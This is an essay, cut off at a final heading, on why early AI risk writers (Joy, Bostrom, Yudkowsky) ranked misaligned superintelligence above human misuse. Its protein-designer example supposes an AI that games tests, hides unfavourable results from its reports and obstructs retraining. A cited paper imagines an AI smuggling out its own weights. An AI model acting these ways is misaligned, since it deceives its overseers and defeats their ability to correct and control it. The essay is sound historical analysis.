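# Why early AI risk writing treated human misuse as secondary to the control problem

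## Misuse, misalignment and the control problem

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed over whether to worry more about people using powerful AI systems to do harm or about the systems themselves doing harm that nobody asked for. Between about 2001 and 2015, the founding writers on the subject, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, came to see the second danger as the more important. They were concerned with AI far more intelligent than any human, and they argued that if nobody could make such a system do what they intended, the character of its owners would hardly matter.

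Attention has since moved toward the people who own and use AI. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Early writers on AI risk had ranked such concerns about human intentions below the concern about uncontrolled machines.

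### The writers and their institutes

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues described the institute's main approach as promoting "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for an advanced AI that reliably benefits humans. They also admitted that the institute was too small to do all the research this required.

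According to the wiki entry *Existential risk*, the philosopher Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study threats to humanity's survival. He and Yudkowsky sometimes wrote together, and their institutes used much of the same vocabulary.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, came from mainstream AI research. He and Peter Norvig wrote the field's leading textbook, which includes a summary of Yudkowsky's ideas on Friendly AI. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to its views, includes a comparison Russell made with chess. Laptop programs now beat any human player, and if machines one day make better moves than people in the real world, Russell expects people to lose there too.

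None of them invented the concern. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener had all raised it in the early decades of computing.

### One protein designer, three kinds of harm

A laboratory might offer outside users an AI system that designs proteins, the large molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. Users describe what they need, and the system returns a design.

Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately by using an AI system or another technology. For example, a user who wants a weapon might ask an AI system for a toxin and receive one that works, even though nothing has gone wrong with the software.

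Now suppose the user is a cancer researcher who wants a protein that blocks a receptor on tumour cells. The system misreads the task and designs a protein that blocks the receptor wherever it occurs, including in heart muscle, and patients in a trial fall ill. This is an accident, because the researcher meant well and the system had no information that its design would hurt anyone.

Misalignment also requires a goal, because an AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. For example, a laboratory might want working medicines but train a system that pursues high scores on the laboratory's screening test. The system could then design molecules that fool the test, and leave out of its reports its own calculations showing that the molecules do nothing for patients. A more capable version might acquire extra computing power, or obstruct engineers who try to retrain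 it, because retraining would end the high scores.

Making an AI system more capable helps prevent accidents but makes misalignment worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), lists better capabilities among the remedies for what it calls mistakes. For example, a drug-design system with a better model of the heart will avoid drugs that affect the heart's receptors. But the same improvement makes a misaligned system better at cheating on safety tests.

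The DeepMind paper sorts risks by who the adversary is, if there is one, because the defences differ. A company can defend against a hostile user by vetting customers, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the model against theft. To defend against a misaligned system, it has to improve training and oversight and, in case those fail, treat the system like an untrusted employee with inside access.

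Real cases can combine misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They count as misuse only what a user does against the developer's wishes, so their definition excludes a laboratory that built the protein designer to make weapons. This gap matters for the older debate because the founding writers worried a good deal about who would build advanced AI, and misuse in the wider sense given above includes a malicious builder.

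The meaning of "accident" has shifted too. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described a field that commonly divided AI risk into misuse and accident, with accident covering any unintended behaviour. By that definition, the heart-damaging protein and the system that games its test are both accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the division left out a great deal, and gave the example of a fatal Uber self-driving car crash in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. Nobody misused anything, and blaming the software ignores the commercial pressure on the engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called risks from such incentives structural.

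Solving misalignment would not prevent misuse either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques could in principle avoid this. For example, the more faithfully the protein designer does what users want, the more useful it is to a user who wants a toxin.

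### Superintelligence and the control problem

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Part of its advantage could be speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, judged it physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. It would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds.

The founding writers expected that such a system might arrive abruptly, through an intelligence explosion. Good described the mechanism in 1965. An AI clever enough to understand its own design could improve it, and each improved version could find further improvements. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that the speed of this process depends on two opposing pressures. Each gain makes the next round of research more productive, but the easiest gains come first and later ones may take more work.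 They thought the process could well move faster than efforts to develop safety measures.

The control problem is how to make a system do what its makers intend when it is more capable than they are. Bostrom and Yudkowsky began their explanation of why this differs from ordinary engineering with the example of a toaster. Its designer imagines bread next to a heating element and makes that safe. The toaster may still catch fire if someone puts cloth in it, because the designer didn't consider that use.

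IBM's engineers could not build Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, by anticipating every position, because chess has too many. They also could not choose its moves themselves, because they did not play well enough to beat a champion. So they gave up predicting individual moves, but they could be confident that the program searched for moves that led to a win.

With a general AI, this loss of foresight extends beyond chess to every domain in which the system acts. Its makers cannot inspect each action beforehand, so they have to verify the system's goals. Unlike a toaster, the system must predict the distant consequences of its actions to follow even a rule as simple as "do nothing whose consequences harm humans."

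Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not assume that an AI able to rewrite its own program would turn hostile. They argued that most such systems would keep the goals they began with, whether good or bad, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people killed. For this reason, Yudkowsky and colleagues rejected adding a conscience to an AI to restrain it against its own preferences. They wanted to find a design whose preferences were acceptable from the start.

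Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an AI could be dangerous through indifference, without hating humans, because it might have other uses for the energy and materials people need to live. Two later theses make this reasoning explicit, orthogonality (almost any goal can go with high intelligence) and instrumental convergence (most goals make power and resources useful).

In these arguments, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell assumed an autonomous agent, not a chatbot that answers a request and stops. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which always aims to win but changes its plan as soon as something blocks it. A superintelligent agent would pursue some outcome in the world in the same way, whether or not it had anything like human desires. Bostrom did consider machines that only answer questions or carry out orders, but part of the worry was that they might behave like agents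 after all.

With a chatbot, the obvious place to look for a harmful purpose is the user. An agent, however, keeps its purpose from one task to the next, and that purpose may be one that no person ever had. This contrast has become less sharp since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, because developers have built language models into agents that act with limited supervision.

Policy documents of the 2020s usually use the term "loss of control" where the founding writers wrote of the control problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment is the usual suspected cause, but there are others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people deliberately release highly autonomous systems, so some losses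 of control would begin with misuse. It also includes cases where AI gradually accumulates economic and political influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

### What the ranking claims

The claim at issue is that misaligned superintelligence is a larger source of catastrophe from AI than malicious users are. Someone can accept this and still fear terrorists with AI assistance. Because the claim is about AI more capable than its makers, a weak chatbot's misbehavior is poor evidence for or against it. MIRI holds an uncompromising version, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whether a company or an army built it, in a democracy or a dictatorship.

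Misuse is the harder side of the comparison to define because it covers very different dangers. A malicious person might command an obedient superintelligence, or might use a far weaker system for help with one step of making a weapon. An argument about one of these dangers doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

"Larger" is ambiguous as well. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) measured a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. He added that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if human action can change its probability. Calling one danger larger than another can therefore mean that it is more probable, that it would be worse if it happened, or that it deserves work first.

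If the view that misuse is secondary to the control problem is a claim about probability, it means that a misaligned superintelligence is more likely to cause catastrophe than human misuse is. Judging that claim requires estimates of when superintelligence will arrive, how hard it is to control, how many people want to cause mass death, and how much AI would help them.

The key term for comparing severity is existential risk, which Bostrom defined as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, however terrible, since humanity could eventually recover. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) supports this distinction with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people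 and one that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a bigger gap between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only the death of everyone destroys the whole human future. By this reasoning, a misaligned superintelligence that would kill everyone is far worse than misuse that could kill only some of humanity. But if misuse could also kill everyone, for instance through an engineered virus, the two do not differ in severity.

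If the ranking is a claim about priority, it means that the next researcher or dollar should go to the control problem. Judging that claim also requires knowing how much difference the work would make.

Some invented numbers show how the readings can give different answers. Suppose that misuse has a 10 per cent chance of killing a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, after which humanity recovers, and that misaligned superintelligence has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. Misuse is five times as probable, but superintelligence would kill ten times as many people and has double the expected toll, at 160 million deaths against 80 million. Now suppose that a given budget could halve the chance of the misuse catastrophe but lower the chance of the superintelligence catastrophe only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Spending the budget on misuse would save 40 million lives in expectation,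 compared with 8 million if it were spent on superintelligence. On these figures, misuse is more probable and deserves the money, although superintelligence is worse on both measures of harm.

That result counts only people now alive, but Bostrom also counted future people. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would then be worth ten trillion lives in expectation, far more than the 40 million. Bostrom calculated that even a reduction of a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

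The calculation rests on moral assumptions that he stated openly, including that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. He therefore proposed maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb for setting priorities. Someone who gives future people much less weight can agree with him about every probability and still put misuse first.

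A writer's position on one reading therefore does not settle the others. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might go extinct, in rough order of probability, put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence lower down. That ranking alone does not determine which problem an additional researcher should work on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

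## Joy (2000) and Bostrom (2002): deliberate misuse comes first

Around 2000, writers on catastrophic technology usually discussed AI together with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines molecule by molecule. They worried at least as much about who would get hold of these technologies as about whether anyone could control them, and they did not start from the view that uncontrolled AI was the greatest danger.

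### Joy's warning

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could make humans an endangered species.

Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. A country that wanted a nuclear weapon needed rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons also usually required large-scale programmes. Governments developed these weapons in their own laboratories, largely for military use, while companies were developing the new technologies for commercial reasons. Joy expected that individuals and small groups with the necessary knowledge would be able to use the new technologies to cause destruction, without large facilities or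 rare materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Self-replication made the prospect worse. A bomb explodes once, but a single organism or microscopic machine that copies itself can become billions, so a very small group could do disproportionate damage. Joy thought of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a contagious disease in revenge. He said people were lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. With nanotechnology, Joy added, an attacker would not have to be suicidal, because he could design devices that destroyed only a certain region or only people with certain genes.

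Robotics fits this account less well, because robots could displace people without anyone misusing them. Joy thought that computers would be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and that such a robot would be only a small step from a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans with the marsupials of South America, almost all of which disappeared within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

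The passage that first troubled Joy was by Kaczynski. Ray Kurzweil had quoted it in a book on intelligent machines, and Joy read it before learning who had written it. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can, and asks who will then make the decisions. In one scenario, the machines do, without having to seize power. People drift into dependence on them, letting them make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is too complex for people to run and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

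Or humans may keep control, in which case a tiny elite will run the large systems and no longer need anybody else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity. A more humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out, and a kind-hearted one would keep people contented but unfree, like domestic animals.

Kaczynski described both a loss of control to machines and a tyranny by an elite whose machines obey it perfectly, and did not say which was more likely. Joy considered Kaczynski's crimes murderous and insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Joy described the whole passage as being about unintended consequences, but that description fits the tyranny poorly, because the elite decides to kill everyone else.

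John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001), replying to Joy in *Don't Count Society Out*, thought he was less worried about malicious use of technology than about technology getting out of control altogether. They had some grounds for this, since Joy wrote that self-replication should give people pause "most of all". But he also warned of a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", and he contrasted the new technologies with older weapons mostly by who could obtain them. He could hold both fears, because a plague that spreads by itself is just as deadly whether someone releases it deliberately or by accident.

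### Relinquishment

Joy considered several remedies before settling on one. He objected that emigration into space would abandon most people on Earth, and that the emigrants might well take the danger with them. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that this shield could itself attack the biosphere, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body.

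The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. The weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer not developing them. Joy wanted to apply the same reasoning to civilian science.

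Joy admitted that verification would be hard. Inspection is most difficult where forbidden research looks like permitted research, and commercial biotechnology or robotics would look very much like the work he wanted to stop. He foresaw an inspection regime on an unprecedented scale, along with new protection for trade secrets, a code of ethics for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath, and whistleblowers willing to accept serious personal consequences.

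Brown and Duguid thought Joy had left society out of his forecast. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but protesters, regulators and consumers quickly forced the industry to retreat. Nanotechnology was still almost entirely at the design stage. At a 2000 conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, a judgment that language models have since overturned.

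Brown and Duguid's argument about replication has lasted better. A replicator needs a suitable environment, and artificial replicators would at first work only under carefully controlled conditions. People can also organise to change the environment, as they did with sanitation and health codes. This is fairly reassuring about a fragile device that escapes from a laboratory, but less so about a person who sets out to build a hardy one. Brown and Duguid accepted that such a person might do savage damage, but they thought it would fall far short of destroying all society.

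### Bostrom's list of sudden endings

Bostrom, who had discussed these subjects with Joy, ranked the dangers, which Joy had not done. In his 2002 paper, he used "bangs" to mean disasters, accidental or deliberate, that wipe out intelligent life on Earth fairly suddenly. He listed eleven of them roughly in order of how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, and said he meant the order mainly as "a basis for further discussion".

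Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the possibility that humans live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, followed by a genetically engineered pathogen and an accident with nanotechnology. Natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming were near the bottom.

Bostrom's argument for ranking deliberate misuse first begins with self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that can feed on organic matter. A malicious person could use them to destroy the biosphere by eating it, poisoning it, burning it or blocking out sunlight. Bostrom judged that such a robot would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a period when the weapon existed without a defence. Like Joy, he noted that governments would find the technology hard to police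 because it required no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories.

Even with a defence against terrorists, states might still fight each other with nanotechnology. Bostrom cited an argument that a standoff between such states would be less stable than the nuclear one, because each side would have strong reasons to keep building weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first.

Bostrom ranked accidents with nanotechnology five places below its deliberate misuse because responsible engineers could do much to prevent them. They could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. These precautions would not stop an attacker, who would leave them out.

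Bostrom did not think the line between malice and accident was always clear. Engineers could in principle have used nuclear technology only for peaceful reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet, but governments built large arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert, creating a risk of accidental war. Military competition could create a similar risk with nanotechnology.

Bostrom's entry on engineered pathogens covers both malice and accident. A "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might build a virus that spread for a long time before it killed. He also described Australian researchers who, while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Their results soon appeared in the open scientific literature.

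In Bostrom's entry on superintelligence, the makers of the first one intend no harm but mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humanity. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis. He considered the film version, a conventional war between humans and robots of about human ability, extremely unlikely.

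In 2002, Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology as the leading danger. He already placed misprogrammed AI above engineered disease, the threat that dominates discussion of AI misuse today. His list of sudden extinctions did not include an attack by a person with an obedient superintelligence.

### Flawed machines and repressive owners

People with an obedient superintelligence appear later in the paper, in a category Bostrom called "shrieks". In a shriek, humanity or its successors reach a far more advanced state but realise only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. He gave three main examples, again in approximate order of probability.

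In the first scenario, an upload, a human mind copied into a computer, could go through an intelligence explosion and then impose its preferences on the world. In the second, a flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it by mistake. The third is a repressive world government, which a small group might establish if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. The future might then reflect only the peculiar values of the superintelligence's owners or designers.

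This ranking is the closest the paper comes to comparing misalignment with misuse of AI. The faulty machine ranks above the group that owns an obedient one, but a single egoistic human who becomes superintelligent ranks above both. Bostrom gave no numbers for any of them and wrote only that such scenarios seemed to have substantial probability.

Bostrom's recommendations favoured AI more clearly than his ranking did. Joy wanted to relinquish dangerous technologies, but Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. A single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be fatal. He supported limiting nanotechnology until defences were ready, with military force as a last resort. He also wanted to influence the order in which technologies arrived by speeding up protective ones and delaying dangerous ones.

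In 2002, Bostrom ranked AI as the fourth most likely cause of sudden extinction, but he still wanted superintelligence developed early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once they had it, it could advise on policy and speed up the development of defences against nanotechnology, whose deliberate misuse he ranked as the most likely cause. He thought that developing nanotechnology before superintelligence would do little to make superintelligence safer.

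### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg gave an informal questionnaire to participants, mainly academics, at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The participants gave their best guess at the chance that various causes would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or end the human species before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers, six of which appear here beside where Bostrom placed the same dangers in 2002.

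| Cause | Place in 2002 list | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 1 | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 4 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 5 | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 6 | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 9 | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

By then, respondents thought AI as likely as nanotechnology weapons to cause extinction, although much less likely to kill a million people. The median estimate for AI halved between a million deaths and a billion, then stayed the same for extinction. Respondents typically seem to have thought that a superintelligent AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. The medians for engineered pandemics fell much more steeply, from a 30 per cent chance of a million deaths to a 2 per cent chance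 of extinction. The median for extinction by nanotechnology weapons was ten times that for a nanotechnology accident, which agrees with Bostrom's view that malice was the greater concern.

The survey cannot show whether misuse of AI is more dangerous than misalignment, because the question covered everyone "killed by superintelligent AI", whoever or whatever had set its goals. Sandberg and Bostrom also told readers to take the figures with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some of them meant zero. They also suspected several biases, including the tendency to give higher probabilities when a general danger is split into separate items. They did not report how many people had answered. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are also presumably more worried about it than most.

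Rough figures like these can be cited for years. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 such estimates and found that researchers often kept citing poorly made ones when sounder ones existed. They recommended more use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing what the others said. The Oxford participants guessed only once. Their answers are better evidence of what interested academics believed in 2008 than of how likely any of these disasters was.

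### De Garis and a war over AI

Hugo de Garis, a designer of "artificial brains", expected people to kill each other over AI before AI could kill them. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) raised the moral dilemmas of machines far more intelligent than humans, which he called artilects, short for "artificial intellects". By 2001 he was forecasting a war over them.

In de Garis's *The Artilect War* (2001), a book-length draft, humanity splits into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects as a kind of religious duty, and "Terrans", who want to forbid them. The Terrans reason that nobody can be sure how an artilect would treat people, and that it might think no more of them than people think of mosquitoes. To them, the only way to eliminate the risk is to stop anyone from building one. If the Cosmists persist, the Terrans will feel justified in killing millions of them to save billions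 of others.

De Garis expected the timing to make this worse. The Terrans would have to strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would lose, and the Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves in advance. A later conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, supports the forecast with a graph of deaths in major wars, from about a million in the Napoleonic Wars to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War. De Garis extended the curve to the late twenty-first century and predicted billions of deaths.

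Three past wars are a weak basis for predicting a fourth. De Garis's other evidence, a show of hands at his lectures that usually split the audience about evenly, is a poor guide to who would fight. But his scenario does not fit neatly on either side of the later debate, because humans do all the killing, deliberately, out of fear of a machine that nobody could control. De Garis was himself divided, and described himself as a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private.

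### What had to change

The change came partly because the expected advances in nanotechnology did not happen. In 2000, Joy thought a breakthrough to assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from molecules, was quite likely within 20 years, but none had come by 2020. Bostrom had also given a reason to stop treating nanotechnology as a separate danger. If superintelligence came first and could quickly develop nanotechnology, the danger from nanotechnology would depend largely on the superintelligence's goals.

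Bostrom ranked nanotechnology accidents below malice because engineers can list the precautions that would keep a replicator harmless. For AI to rank as the top risk, somebody also had to show that even careful, well-meaning makers had no such list for a superintelligence.

Another misuse risk was that a small group would control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. As long as anyone can choose those goals, it matters enormously who does. The founding writers came to doubt that anyone could. They also came to reject Joy's treatment of intelligent machines as one more dangerous technology alongside viruses and nanobots. Yudkowsky objected to this in 2001, arguing that a mind, unlike a tool, might refuse to be misused.

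## Creating Friendly AI (2001): tools that can be misused and minds that can refuse

Yudkowsky (2001) made this objection in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the Singularity Institute's first long treatment of AI safety, released that June. Most of its more than 200 pages are about how to design an AI that wants to help people. A short chapter near the end compares AI with other dangerous technologies and replies to Joy. Yudkowsky discusses malicious and reckless people throughout, but seldom as the owners of an advanced AI that does whatever they tell it.

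### A toaster oven and a conscience

Critics of technology had long complained that it has no conscience, and Yudkowsky agreed that tools have none. A toaster oven doesn't know what it is or that it exists to make toast, so it will set fire to bread as blindly as it toasts it. A tool works equally well for anyone who picks it up. Engineers can add locks and guards, but those block only the misuses they thought of. Yudkowsky argued that a tool nobody could misuse would have to be aware of itself and its purpose, and would therefore no longer be a tool.

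Yudkowsky thought AI was the only dangerous new technology that "can be given a conscience". He imagined a Friendly AI of roughly human ability that worked for the online advertising company DoubleClick but refused to target banner advertisements for cigarette companies. Another, employed in nanotechnology, would work enthusiastically on defences but flatly refuse to develop weapons.

Once mature, a Friendly AI would also refuse its own programmers any request it would refuse anybody else. Yudkowsky answered the question of who he was to decide what "Friendliness" meant with "Absolutely nobody!" He said he was aiming for a mind like Martin Luther King's, at least as philosophically sophisticated as any human who ever lived. Its morality would rest on the mental processes that all humans use to reach their moral views, so the programmers' opinions would carry no special weight.

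If all this worked, Friendliness would also solve much of the misuse problem, because a Friendly AI would refuse to help a dictator who seized it.

In the DoubleClick example, however, Yudkowsky's AI tells its employer to buy a "tool-level AI" instead, and an employer who can do that has lost very little. A refusal prevents harm only if no compliant system can do the same job, or if something stops people from using one that can. A human-level AI might also fail to recognise misuse, for instance if a customer asked it for one innocent-looking part of a weapon.

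### The Sysop

Yudkowsky's most ambitious answer to misuse was the "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would serve as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could do what they liked with their own share of matter, but if they tried to turn it into, for example, a laser aimed at someone's house, the attempt would fail, as a forbidden operation fails on a computer.

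Yudkowsky arrived at the idea by asking what was wrong with the future in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where digital minds live peacefully in many separate communities. If each new superintelligence ran its own community, everyone could choose a definition of Friendliness and live under it. Most might be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and destroy everyone not already behind another superintelligence's defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If the defences were perfect, a ruling class could create and torture trillions of victims inside its own walls, and nobody could rescue them.

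Yudkowsky had thought about cruel rulers with enormous power, and his remedy was to put one trustworthy superintelligence, the Sysop, above all of them. This would make a mistake about Friendliness far more harmful, because nothing could oppose a flawed Sysop. He thought the scenario likely, but he wanted a Friendly AI, not its programmers, to decide whether a Sysop would do more good than harm.

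Yudkowsky also preferred giving such power to an AI rather than a person. He wrote that even if people had a working machine for copying human minds into computers, they should want a Friendly AI to become superintelligent first. Evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse power, and he saw no reason for a designed mind to share it. He proposed testing the AI in "wisdom tournaments", simulations in which it would have to make the right decisions with false information, half its brain shut down and its safeguards switched off. Bostrom's 2002 ranking of possible takeovers reflects a similar distrust of people.

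### Ahead of nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's hurry to build AI came largely from a fear of what people would do with nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted a "seed AI" built before nanotechnology arrived, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself. He worried less about an accident with self-replicating machines than about "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology, which he considered far more likely and far more deadly. He expected weapons to arrive before advanced medical uses, because a machine that works inside a human body is much harder to build than one that attacks in the open air.

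In a 1999 message quoted in the satirical forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of survival. His most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, but he expected nanowar before 2015, so he wanted to speed up AI development.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky compared AI and nanotechnology by how much success with one would reduce the danger from the other. He also believed that AI was intrinsically safer, but said this was logically irrelevant to the comparison. He argued that Friendly AI researchers would develop defences before weapons and that a Sysop would remove the danger from nanotechnology entirely, while safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe. In 2002, Bostrom made nearly the same argument for developing superintelligence early.

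The comparison also affected how good an AI had to be before its makers let it become superintelligent. Yudkowsky wanted a very large margin of safety, but he accepted that waiting was also risky. To use invented figures, if another year of work would lower the chance of a fatal flaw by one percentage point but carried a 2% chance of nanotechnological war, the makers should not wait.

Yudkowsky later decided that rushing had been a mistake. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalled first noticing the danger of extinction in about 1997 or 1998, while arguing with fellow enthusiasts who thought nanotechnology would be easy to defend against. When some of them proposed unassailable walls of diamond, he pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. He was already planning to develop AI as fast as possible, and he found a new reason for the plan instead of rethinking it.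 In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he added that in 2001 he had not called for a halt even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI, because he did not really feel that nature was allowed to kill him.

An argument can be sound even if its author wanted the conclusion beforehand. But the case for hurrying also relied on Yudkowsky's forecast that Friendliness would take at most about a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI. If making an AI safe takes much longer than making it work, a race against nanotechnology is likely to produce an unsafe AI first.

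### Computing power and the lone hacker

Joy had written that "we" should relinquish the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky objected to the word "we", arguing that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. He thought that at most the United States and most other countries would ban AI, while computers kept improving. He suggested that anyone hoping to halt that improvement should first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

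He also thought that fear led people to compare risks badly. In his example, one policy has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all existential risk and a 95 per cent chance of leaving humanity with a 90 per cent risk. The other is certain to leave a 20 per cent risk. Someone who finds every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer the first policy because it offers some hope of complete safety. But its total risk is 85.5 per cent, more than four times the second policy's.

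A ban would be dangerous, in his view, because of the way computing power affects who can build an AI. He listed five relevant factors:

- the intelligence needed to create AI, which falls as computing power grows
- the intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which stays the same
- the intelligence needed to apply that theory
- the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary
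- how much differences in researchers' intelligence affect progress, compared with differences in funding and luck

In 2001, a single chip performed about a billion operations a second, and that figure was doubling every couple of years. Yudkowsky thought only a genius could build an AI with so little computing power, and he hoped they would also understand Friendliness. With more power, cruder methods would start to work, such as evolving programs by trial and selection, and eventually any good hacker might manage it. On a single machine with a thousand times the power of a human brain, someone might create an AI by accident.

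More computing power would not make a theory of Friendliness easier to find, so each year of delay would add more people who could build an AI than people who could build a safe one. If researchers' intelligence still mattered most at that point, the leading project would probably be one that understood the danger. If money mattered most, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted the theory. With extremely plentiful computing power, a project that skipped Friendliness would finish first. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

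Yudkowsky expected that if AI research were banned, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He also thought a ban would make it more likely that the most advanced project belonged to a rogue state or fringe group that cared less about Friendliness.

Joy had also feared small groups and individuals, but mainly because some of them would want to destroy things. Yudkowsky worried more about their carelessness than their malice. In his argument, a hacker who wishes no one harm is still dangerous, because the hacker can build a powerful mind without knowing how to make it Friendly. A rogue state is dangerous for the same reason.

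### Hibbard on politics and power

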